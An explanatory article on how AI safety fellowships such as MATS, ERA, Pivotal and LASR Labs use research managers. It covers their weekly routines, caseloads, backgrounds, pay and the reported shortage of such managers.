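# Research managers at AI safety fellowships

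## How the fellowships divide work between mentors and research managers

AI safety fellowships are funded, full-time programmes in which people near the start of a research career carry out a project on the risks of advanced AI. Most last two to three and a half months. Each project has a mentor, an experienced researcher who directs it and is responsible for the substance of the work. Many programmes also employ research managers, who meet the fellows regularly, usually every week. They check whether the plan is realistic, look for whatever is holding the project up, pass information between fellow and mentor, and discuss what the fellow might do next.

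GovAI, an AI governance research institute that runs a fellowship in London, sets out this division in writing more clearly than most. Its job description, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, gives the manager "primary ownership" of ensuring that about 15 fellows set clear goals and timelines, while the fellows' supervisors have the main responsibility for feedback on the work itself. Other programmes divide the work less clearly, and how they divide it depends a good deal on whether they recruit mentors or fellows first.

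Fellowships have research managers because mentors are short of time. Many mentors also hold research jobs at AI companies, government institutes or universities. In their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme of the MATS fellowship, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 95% of mentors would have had to take time from their own projects to mentor one more fellow. The median fellow in that cohort communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. The mean was three hours, so some mentors gave much more time. One remote fellow, by contrast, described final weeks with a single meeting of 20 to 30 minutes, spent mostly on progress updates.

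### The four programmes

MATS takes about 300 fellows a year in three or four cohorts, according to its job description *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). It has offices in Berkeley and London. In 2023–24, MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. "ML" is machine learning, and "alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The organisation now calls itself MATS Research and also supports work on governance and security, so the old name no longer fits well. Waudo (2026), in *MATS Residency Winter 2027*, advertised the coming intake as a "residency", but MATS still calls it a research fellowship in its job descriptions.

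MATS has described research management most fully for its winter 2023–24 programme. The 63 fellows, nearly all of whom spent at least part of the programme in Berkeley, had about ten weeks for research. They wrote a research plan halfway through and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. MATS expected most publications to come from the extension, which ran from April to July and which fellows had to apply for.

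ERA runs its fellowship in Cambridge. In 2023 the name stood for Existential Risk Alliance, and fellows worked on several kinds of threat to humanity's survival. The current ERA:AI Fellowship concentrates on AI. It lasts ten weeks and pays a £10,000 stipend (Saeed, 2026, *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship Winter 2027*). According to ERA's September 2025 job advert, *AI Research Managers*, a cohort has more than 30 separate projects in AI governance, technical AI safety and areas between the two.

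Pivotal works from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety organisations share. It planned a nine-week fellowship in summer 2026 for about 25 fellows, each with a mentor from outside Pivotal. Tobias H, writing for Pivotal, announced that the next fellowship would have 15 weeks of research, starting on January 18, 2027. Fellows typically produce a paper or a policy brief, which Pivotal said in late 2025 was usually 10 to 20 pages long. Fellows with strong projects can continue for up to six more months with extension funding.

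Fellows at London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs also work at LISA. They work in teams of three or four, and each team writes one academic paper under a supervisor, which is LASR's word for a mentor. LASR Labs has scheduled its winter 2027 programme for 13 weeks, from January 11 to April 9, and pays each fellow £15,000 towards living costs.

### How the post arose at MATS

MATS originally had no research managers. Until the autumn of 2023, it offered "Scholar Support", optional one-to-one sessions in which staff advised fellows on planning, productivity, careers and communication. Rocket and colleagues explain that the service took over some jobs mentors would otherwise have done, such as listening to half-formed ideas and settling conflicts between fellows. It also helped fellows get more out of their meetings with mentors.

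Scholar Support's weakness was that its staff met fellows and MATS's leadership but did not usually meet mentors, so what they learned about a project seldom reached the person directing it. Two fellows with the same mentor could also have different support staff, in which case nobody was well placed to notice if both fellows were stuck on the same problem.

During the extension in autumn 2023, MATS's programme coordinator in London tried another arrangement with Ethan Perez, a mentor and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. In a compulsory weekly check-in, MATS staff asked each of Perez's fellows how the project was going, what was slowing it down most, how much computing power the fellow was using and the project would need, and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez that week. The research manager condensed the answers into a weekly report that showed Perez the state of every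 project. The request for feedback also let fellows raise complaints about the mentoring without doing so face to face.

Perez wrote that the notes were adding "almost all of the value" of the one-to-one check-ins with fellows, and wished that the scheme had started sooner. This is the view of one mentor, who had helped to run the pilot, and it concerns how well informed Perez was. The pilot produced no figures on whether the fellows' research improved. Still, Perez's comment is directly relevant to the fault that MATS had found in Scholar Support.

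MATS made research management its main form of support from winter 2023–24, a change it had partly expected. In their retrospective on the previous summer's programme, the staff had argued that mentors would benefit from knowing how their fellows were doing, and that fellows would benefit from support staff who understood the mentor's aims, especially if those aims changed during the programme. Meeting a research manager seems to have no longer been compulsory for everyone, since only 92% of the 56 fellows who answered that winter's final survey had done so at least once. One mentor credited the manager with giving the fellows' projects a structure that the mentor had lacked the time, and to some extent the ability, to provide.

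The new arrangement gave fellows less privacy. MATS had kept Scholar Support separate from the evaluation of fellows so that they would admit difficulties without fearing for their standing. A manager who reports to the mentor every week cannot offer quite the same confidentiality, and MATS considers the mentor's endorsement when deciding who receives an extension. MATS planned to have staff summarise a fellow's situation for the mentor only if the fellow consented. It also kept a separate community manager whom fellows could approach about conflicts and mental health concerns.

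Since then, the job at MATS has moved closer to the research. According to MATS's current job description, *Research Manager* (2026), managers talk to both fellows and mentors, may comment on paper drafts, and may join a project team in a supporting role. Those with a background in theory give feedback on the direction of the research, which would mainly be the supervisor's job under GovAI's division. A few managers have become co-authors. Managers' involvement varies greatly between fellows. A research manager in MATS's London office wrote in *About my job* that with some fellows the relationship could amount to little more than a weekly progress check.

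Growth has also added a layer of management at MATS, where senior research managers each lead one to four others while supporting fellows themselves. MATS now lists research management capacity, along with funding, office space and housing, among the constraints that can lead it to change how many fellows a mentor receives during a cycle. In winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues named only two bottlenecks on admissions: funding for fellows and mentors' time.

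### Finding mentors at ERA and Pivotal

MATS selects its mentors first, then selects fellows to the mentors' specifications. The choice of mentor therefore determines the research area and often the outline of the project. In 2023, ERA instead admitted fellows who had a research proposal but no mentor, and its research managers helped them find one, according to ERA's account of that year's programme.

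Managers did much of their work before the fellowship began. They took part in hiring the fellows, helped refine each proposal and looked for a suitable mentor. They also worked out a theory of change with each fellow, an account of how the project's results would reduce a risk. This took one to three hours of meetings per fellow, and another hour or two of reading. The mentor adjusted the project's scope, discussed specialist questions with the fellow during the programme and commented on the results. Meanwhile, the manager followed progress, helped with obstacles and tried to improve communication between the fellow and the mentor.

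ERA's research managers refined fellows' proposals before any mentor saw them, which gave them more influence on the research than the word "manager" suggests. ERA first called the post "Cause Area Lead" (a cause area is a field of risk, such as AI), and that title describes this early work better. But ERA acknowledged that managers usually lacked specialist knowledge of the projects they were helping to define. They worked from the fellow's own proposal, asked open questions and directed fellows to people or readings that could help them. Most fellows, though not all, found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with their mentors than with their managers.

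ERA had no standard procedure for approaching possible mentors, which contributed to a feeling among fellows that parts of the programme were less professional than they could have been. There were also proposals for the fellow, manager and mentor to meet together more often. When the three rarely meet, the manager has to infer the mentor's view from what the fellow passes on. MATS had found the same gap in Scholar Support, but from the other side.

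ERA's managers still help choose and shape projects. Its September 2025 advert listed guiding fellows "in finding & scoping their projects" among the duties. In autumn 2026, ERA advertised on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* for a full-time manager in Cambridge to guide research on the overlap between AI and biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. An advert from earlier that year, *AIxBio Research Managers*, was probably also ERA's. It offered part-time posts, in Cambridge or remote, with five to eight projects per manager and scoping again among the duties.

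Pivotal adopted some of ERA's approach. Tilman Räuker, who co-wrote ERA's account of 2023 and had been a research manager there for technical AI safety, joined as one of Pivotal's two directors when CHERI became Pivotal. For its winter 2025 fellowship, Pivotal sought research managers by field (AI governance and policy, technical AI safety, and biosecurity) and preferred candidates with research experience in one of them. Their duties at the time included reviewing proposals and pairing fellows with mentors, much as at ERA.

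For its cohort in the third quarter of 2025, Pivotal published a list of mentors and asked applicants to apply to one or more of them. Previously, it had selected fellows first and then matched them with mentors. Pivotal wanted to begin with well-scoped projects on questions that the mentors had already thought about carefully. Applicants could still ask for a match, but this was no longer the main route. Pivotal recommended that applicants who wanted a match also apply to ERA, which suggests that ERA was still matching fellows with mentors in 2025.

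Research managers at Pivotal have less to settle before the fellows arrive, because the mentor and the rough shape of the project are in place from the start. In the summer 2026 programme, managers supported each fellow weekly with scoping, obstacles and career planning, alongside the fellow's weekly one-to-one meeting with the mentor. Managers therefore still help with scoping, but within limits set by the mentor. Pivotal also still recruits by field, and in spring 2026 it was looking for managers in AI safety and biodefence. It describes its practice in a *Guide to Research Management*. In a May 2026 post, *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a former research manager at MARS, another fellowship, refers readers to section 1.3 of that guide for a description of the typical role.

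### Management without the title at LASR Labs

In its announcement of the winter 2027 programme, LASR Labs promises each team a supervisor and "support and management from LASR", but it does not use the title "research manager" or say which role provides this support. It offers help with accountability and productivity, career coaching, and workshops on writing, engineering and research. Much of this is what research managers provide at other fellowships. LASR Labs does not specify whether one person supports each team or several staff share the work.

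The programme's design also replaces some of the work that managers do elsewhere. Fellows spend the first week studying and criticising a handful of technical projects with help from LASR's staff. They then state their preferences, and LASR sorts them into teams. Choosing a question is therefore an exercise for the whole cohort, whereas at ERA a manager and a single fellow spent hours on it before the programme.

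For the remaining 12 weeks, every team works on writing and submitting a paper. LASR gives "group accountability" as one reason to prefer its programme. This might replace part of a weekly check-in, because three colleagues who depend on a result will notice quickly if it does not arrive, whereas someone working alone may have only the mentor and the manager to notice.

Research managers are still useful when fellows work in teams. At MARS, the former manager who recommends Pivotal's guide looked after six research groups. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* gives the example of a three-month contract in which one named manager works across five groups, each with a mentor and three or four fellows. These groups have the same make-up as a LASR team and its supervisor.

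## What a research manager does each week

Research managers usually meet each fellow one-to-one every week, and much of their other work follows from what comes up in those meetings. Cameron Holmes described this routine in *About my job*, based on work at MATS's London office in 2025. Holmes mostly supported fellows in the extension, who already had projects under way, and cautioned that the main programme in Berkeley might be different. ERA's account of its 2023 fellowship covers fellows who were starting new projects, and includes managers' estimates of the hours they spent on each task.

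### The weekly meeting

Holmes's meetings with a fellow lasted about 30 minutes. Holmes asked how the fellow was and how the project was going, then talked through the latest results and looked for weaknesses in the experiments the fellow planned to run next. They set goals for the coming week and prepared for the fellow's next meeting with the mentor by working out what the fellow was unsure about and needed the mentor's help with. This preparation matters most when the mentor only has time for a short meeting.

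Half an hour is a short time to cover all this, and fellows do not always say what is wrong. In a post by several MATS research managers about their work, Avery Griffin, who used to do the job, described having 30 minutes to find out how a fellow was doing, including what was on their mind that they had not mentioned. Jeffrey Heninger, another of the managers, wrote that fellows need different things. Some benefit most from discussing their research topic in detail and others from help with scheduling, while some mainly need to talk about how they are coping with an intensive programme.

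ERA's managers spent an hour on each meeting and half an hour preparing for it. Most of them adapted a shared template. The agenda for the second week began with any pressing questions, then turned to the fellow's upcoming midpoint presentation, where the manager was to stress that content mattered more than polished slides. Next, the manager asked how things were going and whether the fellow's goals had changed since the start. The agenda also left time for whatever the fellow wanted to discuss, and the meeting ended with concrete deliverables for the following week.

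ERA advised managers to hold the meeting at the same time every week and not to add topics on the spot, so that fellows could come prepared. The manager led the discussion and took notes. The meeting had an open slot, but some fellows wanted more unstructured time for quick feedback and reflection.

### How a manager can change the research

The mentor directs the project, but a manager's questions can change what the fellow does, often starting with the project's scope. ERA suggested that managers ask who should be involved, what success would look like, when the project was due, where the fellow could get help, why the project mattered and how to approach it. A fellow who cannot describe success probably has a topic but not yet a question, and it is better to discover this in the first week because the programme lasts only about ten weeks.

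*Six Research Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them*, a guide by an AI governance researcher mainly for research managers, recommends starting with a written plan that includes the timeline, collaborators, audience and place of publication. It gives the example of someone who finishes a report after months of work, only to find that the deadline for the ideal conference passed two weeks earlier. Choosing the audience early can also change the research question, since research for officials about to make a decision has to address that decision.

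ERA's managers found a written theory of change useful when a project changed direction. Suppose a fellow plans to show that a new monitoring method catches deceptive behaviour in AI models, so that companies will adopt it. If the method fails, the fellow can check which steps in the theory still hold. If companies still need a better monitor, the fellow can try another method without looking for a new topic. A fellow who never wrote the steps down has to reconstruct them when the project is already in trouble.

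Managers can also correct estimates of how long the work will take. ERA's examples of optimistic planning include expecting to write a section in only a day, and planning to use a software library's implementation of a method when the library had none. Weekly goals reveal these mistakes within days. *Six Research Pitfalls* also suggests reference class forecasting, which means basing estimates on how long similar projects took. Published papers rarely include this information, but their authors will often provide it if asked. The guide recommends deciding in advance what to do if the project runs late, such as narrowing its scope or submitting it to a less ambitious venue.

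However, caution about time can conflict with ambition. Some ERA fellows wished their managers had reminded them more often of the ambitious goals they started with, and one noticed that their manager's ambitions for the project differed from their own. A manager who cuts the project's scope after every delay may help the fellow finish something no longer worth doing.

None of this requires the manager to be an expert in the subject. Holmes found that it was sometimes enough to discuss "The Project With Alice" in the abstract, asking the fellow about priorities, collaboration and what they were uncertain of. *Six Research Pitfalls* describes a more systematic method. The researcher breaks the plan into simple claims, asks what would have to be true for each one to hold, and identifies the assumptions the conclusion depends on. They then test those assumptions early by asking an expert, reading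 the literature or doing a rough calculation. A manager without specialist knowledge can ask all the questions but may not be able to judge the answers, so they can put the fellow in touch with someone who knows the field.

Holmes had to make a conscious effort to challenge fellows. Holmes warned that a manager who gives a lot of support but too little criticism early in a project can steer the fellow towards an unfruitful path, "such as running uninformative experiments". An experiment is uninformative if the fellow would draw the same conclusion, or take the same next step, whatever the result. The manager can often catch this by asking what the fellow would do differently if the result came out the other way. Holmes based the warning on personal experience and gave no figures on how often this happens, but two weeks of such experiments would use up a fifth of a ten-week project.

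### Between meetings

Holmes estimated that follow-up work took about 60 minutes per fellow, though it came in bursts. Much of it was commenting on project plans, blog posts and papers. Holmes also helped with applications for jobs, grants and PhDs, and sorted out practical matters such as getting access to computing power and having expenses reimbursed. If a fellow needed something from MATS, the manager would argue for it. Other managers offered more specialised help, such as reviewing code.

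At ERA, managers spent up to half an hour a week per fellow reading sections of text, important emails or faulty code. They gave feedback using criteria that emphasised reasoning transparency, which means showing how the author reached a conclusion and how confident they are in it. After the fellowship, they spent another one to two hours reading the final output. Managers also spent up to an hour a week with each fellow discussing careers and ideas about existential risk, and introduced fellows to other researchers. The need for introductions varied a lot between research areas.

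Unplanned conversations took more time than ERA had expected, up to an hour a week in person for each fellow and up to half an hour on Slack. Some fellows said they wanted their manager to ask about their project during coffee breaks. ERA assumed that others would find this stressful, so managers discussed the project with them only if it came up naturally. Remote managers had fewer of these informal conversations, which matters because some fellows valued them more than anything else their manager did.

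### Reports to mentors

Managers can also take on some of the mentor's work. Holmes's list includes summarising the notes from fellows' meetings, with anything sensitive removed, and helping fellows prepare demonstrations of their results. Managers can plan a stream's milestones and run its project management sessions too. This is meant to let mentors and fellows spend more of their time together on the research.

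The summaries can also alert mentors to problems early. If a fellow has spent a week waiting for computing power, the mentor can find out before the next meeting and suggest other work. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025), senior managers at MATS also meet each of their research managers weekly to follow fellows' progress. They tell the research director or the London director about any fellows or projects at risk, and they report conflicts between researchers to the community lead.

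Fellows could write the reports to mentors themselves. Throughout their careers they will need to keep busy supervisors informed and get useful advice in return, and they get less practice if someone else does it for them. The manager could write the reports at first and gradually help the fellow take over. But fellows in the main programme have very little time, and although they can learn to write progress reports elsewhere, they may not get another chance to work so closely with their mentor. The extension is a better time to teach the skill because fellows then have several more months and work more independently.

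Henry Sleight, who wrote the reports for Ethan Perez in the 2023 pilot, had fellows edit each report before it went to Perez. This was a reasonable compromise, because editing a report takes much less time than writing one but still gives the fellow some practice and a chance to correct errors and remove anything they would rather keep private. Sleight also spent a fair amount of time helping fellows prepare for meetings with their supervisors.

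### Too much structure

Managers can also ask fellows for too many reports. In one second-hand account from London, a technical manager had each member of a research team write every morning what they would achieve that day, write again at the end of the day, and make a slideshow for their weekly one-to-one meeting. The team was unhappy with this. Technical work requires long periods of concentration, which frequent reports and meetings interrupt even when each is short.

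Researchers may report less honestly if their manager mainly rewards people whose projects are going to plan. Someone whose experiment has failed then has a reason to keep quiet about it, so the manager and mentor learn last about the results they most need to discuss.

This is more an argument against imposing the same routine on everyone than against daily reports. Holmes listed daily check-ins, as short meetings or written updates, among the services a manager might offer. They could suit a fellow who has trouble getting started and wants someone to report to. ERA's managers learned to ask fellows at the start what kind of support they wanted, and to adjust it as the project and the mentor's availability changed. Some of their fellows preferred a manager who left them mostly alone.

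### How many fellows one manager can support

Holmes's estimates add up to an hour and a half per fellow each week, if the hour of follow-up is a weekly average. At ERA, the meeting and its preparation alone took that long. Adding the upper estimates for feedback, discussion of ideas, chance conversations and Slack brings the total to four and a half hours.

| Estimate | Hours per fellow each week | Hours for 6 fellows | Hours for 12 fellows |
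|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *About my job* | 1.5 | 9 | 18 |
| ERA, minimum | 1.5 | 9 | 18 |
| ERA, maximum | 4.5 | 27 | 54 |

On any of these estimates, a manager could therefore support six fellows in a 40-hour week. A manager could support 12 only if each needed less than about three hours and 20 minutes and the manager had no other duties. The maximum is probably too high for a whole group, since few managers would have 12 fellows who all needed every kind of help in the same week. But the weekly figures leave out some large tasks. At ERA's 2023 rates, working out theories of change for 12 fellows before the programme would take 24 to 60 hours, and reading their final outputs would take another 12 to 24.

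Most managers also have other duties. MATS expects them to work on internal projects within a 40-hour week, and Pivotal Research asked managers for its winter 2025 fellowship to help select fellows and design workshops. At the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs fellowships in Massachusetts, research management makes up 0.7 of a full-time post and programme work the other 0.3, according to *Research Manager, AI Safety*. If full time means 40 hours, that leaves 28 hours a week for fellows, enough for 18 at Holmes's rate or six at ERA's maximum.

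Advertised caseloads vary almost as widely. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, used "something like 6 scholars" as a rough figure for one manager. In its December 2025 job description for senior managers, MATS expected a sub-team of three or four research managers to support roughly 20 to 64 fellows, depending on what the fellows and their mentors needed. Divided equally, that is between five and 21 fellows per manager, which puts Filan's figure near the bottom of the range. At the top, a manager would spend about 32 hours a week on fellows even at Holmes's rate, leaving only a day for everything else. The load would be somewhat lower if the senior manager also took on some fellows.

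Each research manager at GovAI has 10 to 15 fellows per cohort and meets each fellow weekly, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. At Holmes's rate of 1.5 hours per fellow, that would take 15 to 22.5 hours a week. The job is full-time, but managers also run events and help choose about 100 fellows a year from nearly 20,000 applications.

Part-time posts leave less time for work outside meetings. ERA's *Join the Team*, from September 2025, offered both a full-time post and a contract of 10 to 20 hours a week, with up to 15 projects or fellows per manager. At the lowest rate of 1.5 hours per fellow, 15 fellows would take 22.5 hours a week, so a part-time manager would presumably have fewer. An April 2026 advert, *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, listed five to eight projects for about 5 to 20 hours a week. It was probably also ERA's,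 because it offered the same pay range and the same choice of Cambridge or remote work. A manager with five projects and five hours a week could hold the one-hour meetings that ERA held in 2023, but would have no time to prepare for them or read drafts.

Another part-time post from that month, *Research Manager, AI Governance*, covered 8 to 14 fellows and was mostly in London. The advert did not give the weekly hours, but at Holmes's rate the fellows would take 12 to 21 hours a week. It also did not name the employer, and its description was an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of what any particular programme expects.

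Research managers can spend less time in meetings when fellows work in teams. The three-month contract described in *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* covers 15 to 20 fellows in five groups. Meeting each group for an hour would take five hours a week, whereas meeting each fellow for an hour would take 15 to 20. However, a fellow may not want to discuss a conflict or a lack of confidence in front of the group.

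Hours also don't fully measure the load, because supporting people through difficulties can be emotionally tiring. At MATS's London office, managers could take difficult cases to a senior manager, and they met weekly to discuss anonymised examples. Senior managers need time to give this support. After becoming a senior manager, Holmes supported half as many fellows and spent less than half of the working week on direct research management.

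## Who becomes a research manager

MATS listed 28 research managers on its team page in November 2026, including one senior manager. Many took the job in mid-career, and most had worked mainly outside AI safety. At least 11 have doctorates, five of them in AI or machine learning. The other doctorates are in subjects such as nanotechnology, pharmaceutical science and neuroscience.

### Backgrounds at MATS

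The largest group worked in software, data or machine learning. Skylar spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and changed careers in 2025 after taking part in AI Safety Camp and a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches newcomers about AI safety. Perusha has 18 years' experience as a software developer and a PhD in deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error.

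Others were academic scientists. Srija worked on machine learning for earth science at NASA. Jeffrey Heninger researched plasma physics for fusion power, then studied the history of technology at AI Impacts, a research group. Heninger also taught physics to undergraduates for several years, and sees research management as something between research and teaching.

A smaller group came from government and policy. Maureen, the senior manager, was a US diplomat for a decade. Jason, a lawyer, led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. He now helps fellows with policy and governance research. A few managers have been coaches, but none came from coaching alone. Bryce was a software engineer as well as a productivity coach, and Henning ran a coaching practice while working as a machine learning engineer.

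Some managers are former fellows. Rich left a physics PhD in 2018 to become a software engineer, and later worked at MATS with the mentor Marius Hobbhahn on ways to monitor AI models without looking inside them. Claire Short took part in two MATS cohorts and founded Athena, a mentoring programme for women in AI safety research. However, Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that relatively few former fellows had taken management jobs of this kind.

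### Where the post leads

Avery Griffin also started as a fellow. Griffin applied to AI Safety Camp in late 2021, which led to a grant that let Griffin leave a job and focus on research. Griffin then joined MATS as a fellow and later became a research manager, but had left that role by the time MATS published the managers' joint account of their work.

Daniel Filan did a PhD in AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, but decided against a research career. Filan had particularly enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work, and found a job at MATS that mostly involved doing so. As a senior research manager, Filan also ran mentor selection for about a year and a half. Filan then worked on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but has since left, according to METR's *Daniel Filan*. The podcast that Filan ran while working at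 MATS has continued since Filan left METR. In *50*, an August episode, Filan (2026) interviewed the forecaster Eli Lifland.

Cameron Holmes studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services before joining MATS at the start of 2025. Holmes helped expand the London team and became a senior manager, then moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the profile *Cameron Holmes*, Holmes gives the new job title as research manager in AISI's alignment team.

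The title "research manager" means something different at AISI than at MATS. In 2025, AISI advertised for a research manager to manage a team of mathematicians and machine learning scientists, recruit more of them and recommend outside research for funding. It looked for people who had managed strong research or engineering teams and had hands-on experience with large language models. At MATS, choosing fellows and directing their research is mainly the mentors' job.

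Other research managers have moved into senior jobs at MATS. Nate Delaney-Busch, who has a PhD in cognitive neuroscience and worked as a data scientist at medical startups, became interim scientific director. Cory, who had led research teams at Uber, became chief of staff. Keivan, a professor of AI at Lancaster University, went from senior research manager in London to head of the residency programme.

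### Managers at the other fellowships

ERA recruited people closer to academic research. In late 2024, it had five research managers: two for AI safety, two for AI governance and one for technical governance, which applies technical work to policy questions. Fazl Barez was a research fellow at Oxford working on safety and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Richard Moulange was finishing a PhD in biomedical machine learning at Cambridge, and Rudolf Laine had been a MATS fellow. Morgan Simpson had held two research fellowships, and Yulu Niki Pi was a PhD researcher at Warwick. These backgrounds suited ERA's approach, in which managers helped fellows refine their proposals.

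Tilman Räuker, who moved from ERA to Pivotal, was recruiting research managers in early 2024, when Pivotal was still called CHERI. For the winter 2025 fellowship, he and Tobias Häberli were the contacts for applicants. Pivotal chose its managers through a written application, a structured interview, a short paid work test and a final unstructured interview, and it welcomed applicants from outside academia.

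LASR Labs' closest equivalent to a research manager is probably its programme manager. It advertised for one when it opened applications for its spring 2025 programme.

### Qualifications and pay

In October 2026, MATS was hiring research managers to start in January 2027. It asked for two to five years' experience in some combination of technical research, policy work, mentoring, and managing projects, research or people. Applicants also needed a degree in science or social science, or equivalent experience, and had to know the basic ideas of AI safety. A PhD was an advantage but not required.

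MATS encourages managers to use the expertise they already have in theory, engineering, management or communication. An engineering specialist helps fellows become better research engineers and builds internal tools. A communication specialist helps fellows present their work to influential audiences, and a management specialist also advises mentors on managing people.

The jobs are full-time and mostly in person, although managers can work remotely between cohorts. Those with a strong policy background can work from Washington, DC, for part of the week. When other fellowships' adverts state the pay, it is usually lower, and some of their jobs last only a few months.

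| Post | Advertised | Terms | Annual pay at the full-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, research manager | October 2026 | Full-time | $130,000–$180,000 in Berkeley; £85,000–£130,000 in London |
| MATS, senior research manager | October 2026 | Full-time | Up to $200,000 or £150,000 |
| CBAI, research manager | 2026 | 70% research management | $100,000–$145,000 |
| *Research Manager, AI Governance*, employer not named | April 2026 | Part-time and fixed-term, mostly in London | £58,500–£70,000 |
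| Pivotal, research manager | Autumn 2024 | 70% to full-time, until March 2025 | £42,000 |

MATS's minimum salary in London is £15,000 above the top rate for the part-time governance post and about twice what Pivotal offered, although Pivotal's figure is two years older. A short contract also pays for only part of the year, so someone who worked at Pivotal for 70% of full-time hours from October to March would have earned about £14,700, unless Pivotal adjusted the salary for their experience. That might suit a PhD student or a researcher between jobs, but would be difficult for someone leaving an established career.

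Pay at MATS has also risen in London. In December 2025, MATS offered senior managers there £105,000 to £130,000 and required at least three years' management experience and two in a technical industry. Less than a year later, a London research manager who led no team could earn £130,000. The maximum for senior managers in Berkeley stayed at $200,000.

### People skills and technical knowledge

MATS's managers agree that the job is mainly about people, but they disagree about how much a new manager needs to know about research. One manager, writing after six months at MATS, thought the most important qualification was wanting to help others, because that motivation seemed innate, while a manager could learn about AI safety or project management later. This manager did not enjoy doing research and preferred the title "research coach".

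The joint MATS post, written by research managers, also puts enjoying work with people first. But it argues that a manager "can't simply be friendly and supportive without any technical background", because fellows need useful feedback on their research. It says managers often have advanced degrees in computer science, physics, mathematics or similar subjects.

Holmes took a position between these two. Holmes had found that managers could sometimes help without expert knowledge of a project, but when a reader of *About my job* asked what potential managers should check about themselves, Holmes recommended a broad understanding of the field and an interest in keeping up with it. Such a manager can see where a project fits into the field without being able to do the research.

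MATS's managers have compared their strengths by dividing 15 points among parts of the job. Holmes gave six to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching. Others divided their points very differently, which suggests there is more than one way to do the job well.

The right balance probably also depends on the fellow. A fellow whose mentor answers technical questions promptly may mainly need help with planning and confidence, while one whose mentor is often unavailable may need a manager who can tell whether an experiment worked. A programme with several managers can match them to fellows, but a sole manager has to provide both kinds of help.

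MATS's hiring is closer to the view in the joint post. All 28 managers have some background in research, engineering, data or policy. Kidd told Haimes that people can pick up operations skills by joining a well-run organisation, whereas technical skills are harder to learn on the job. However, this mainly shows what MATS looks for in recruits. An experienced coach with little technical knowledge might still do the job well, particularly for fellows who have strong technical mentors.

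### The shortage of research managers

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that research management "seems to be a substantial bottleneck", and gave two reasons: the work requires some familiarity with AI safety research as well as interpersonal skills and management experience, and people who want to work on AI safety generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's.

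80,000 Hours added that a great research manager often does not need to be a great researcher. It suggested that project managers, people managers and executive coaches could all do well. It still expected some knowledge of the research, but its view is closer to that of the manager who put helping people first.

The claim came from a conversation with Kidd, though 80,000 Hours said other leaders in the field had told it similar things. Kidd knows from experience how hard it is to recruit for these posts, but also has an interest in attracting applicants to MATS. 80,000 Hours did not say how many posts were vacant or how many qualified people applied for each, so it is hard to tell how serious the shortage is.

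In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations lacked senior people to supervise junior researchers. It also found growing demand for "amplifiers", who support research by managing projects or turning technical work into action. Kidd told Haimes that amplifiers were the greatest hiring need at AI safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff. The report on the interviews summarised impressions, and research managers are only one kind of amplifier, so this is better evidence of a general shortage of managers who understand research than of a shortage at fellowships in particular.

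Low status may discourage some people from becoming research managers. Kidd said that AI safety culture gives researchers most of the credit, and that MATS's operations staff had seen people's faces fall when they mentioned their jobs. Yet MATS had plenty of applicants for operations posts and had recently hired only 2% to 3% of them. If research management attracts similar interest, the shortage is probably of applicants with the technical background, and its size would depend partly on how much technical knowledge programmes require.

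Training could help, but Kidd said the field had no good training process for amplifiers. Research fellowships are a poor substitute because they teach people to produce research, whereas an amplifier's success depends on how much other people benefit. The manager who wrote after six months at MATS recommended trying similar work part-time first, such as mentoring on Algoverse's AI research programme, which trains its mentors and does not expect them to be technical experts. This manager, who received an offer from MATS about three months after an unsuccessful application, also encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure of their chances.

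### A three-month contract

In May 2026, a former research manager at MARS proposed another way to find managers. Researchers who had done some work in AI safety but did not yet have a full-time job could spend three months managing groups on a fellowship. The author argued that this might help their research careers more than three months of their own research.

The main benefit to the manager would be seeing several projects at once. A manager with five groups sees five mentors' methods and five sets of mistakes in three months, while a researcher would need more than a year to take part in as many projects. The manager also practises setting priorities, dividing up work and keeping a team motivated, which is useful to someone who later wants to lead a research group.

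The contract could also help the manager find a job later. They would get to know the mentors and fellows in every group, some of whom might provide introductions or references. This part of the argument is plausible, because the employers MATS interviewed gave most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to a recommendation from someone they trusted. But a mentor who has seen someone run meetings and keep projects on schedule may not be able to vouch for their research ability.

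The author conceded that managers would make no progress on their own research agenda during the contract and might lose momentum on existing projects. Managing people could also be emotionally tiring. Researchers without a first-author publication should probably get one before becoming managers, because another paper adds less to a career once someone has a few. Mentors may also hire fellows whose work impresses them, an opportunity managers may not have.

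The author wanted to highlight neglected advantages of the contract and admitted that the comparison was not entirely fair to research. The claim that managing would do more good also depended on Kidd's view that research managers are scarce and, as the author acknowledged, on how easily someone else could fill each role. Short contracts could bring fellowships managers with recent research experience, but a manager who leaves after three months takes that experience with them, and the programme has to train a replacement for the next cohort.

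## What effect research managers have on fellows' research

A fellow with a legal background joined Pivotal's winter 2025 fellowship to study when AI companies should be legally liable for harm, particularly in the UK. Between the offer in December and the start in February, the fellow and a research manager worked out which direction to take and which mentors to approach. Three or four promising mentors were unavailable, and the fellow found one only shortly before the programme began. Over the next nine weeks, the manager, who was not an expert in the subject, checked that the fellow's research process, use of time and general direction were sound. Unlike most of the cohort, the fellow had finished a paper by the end.

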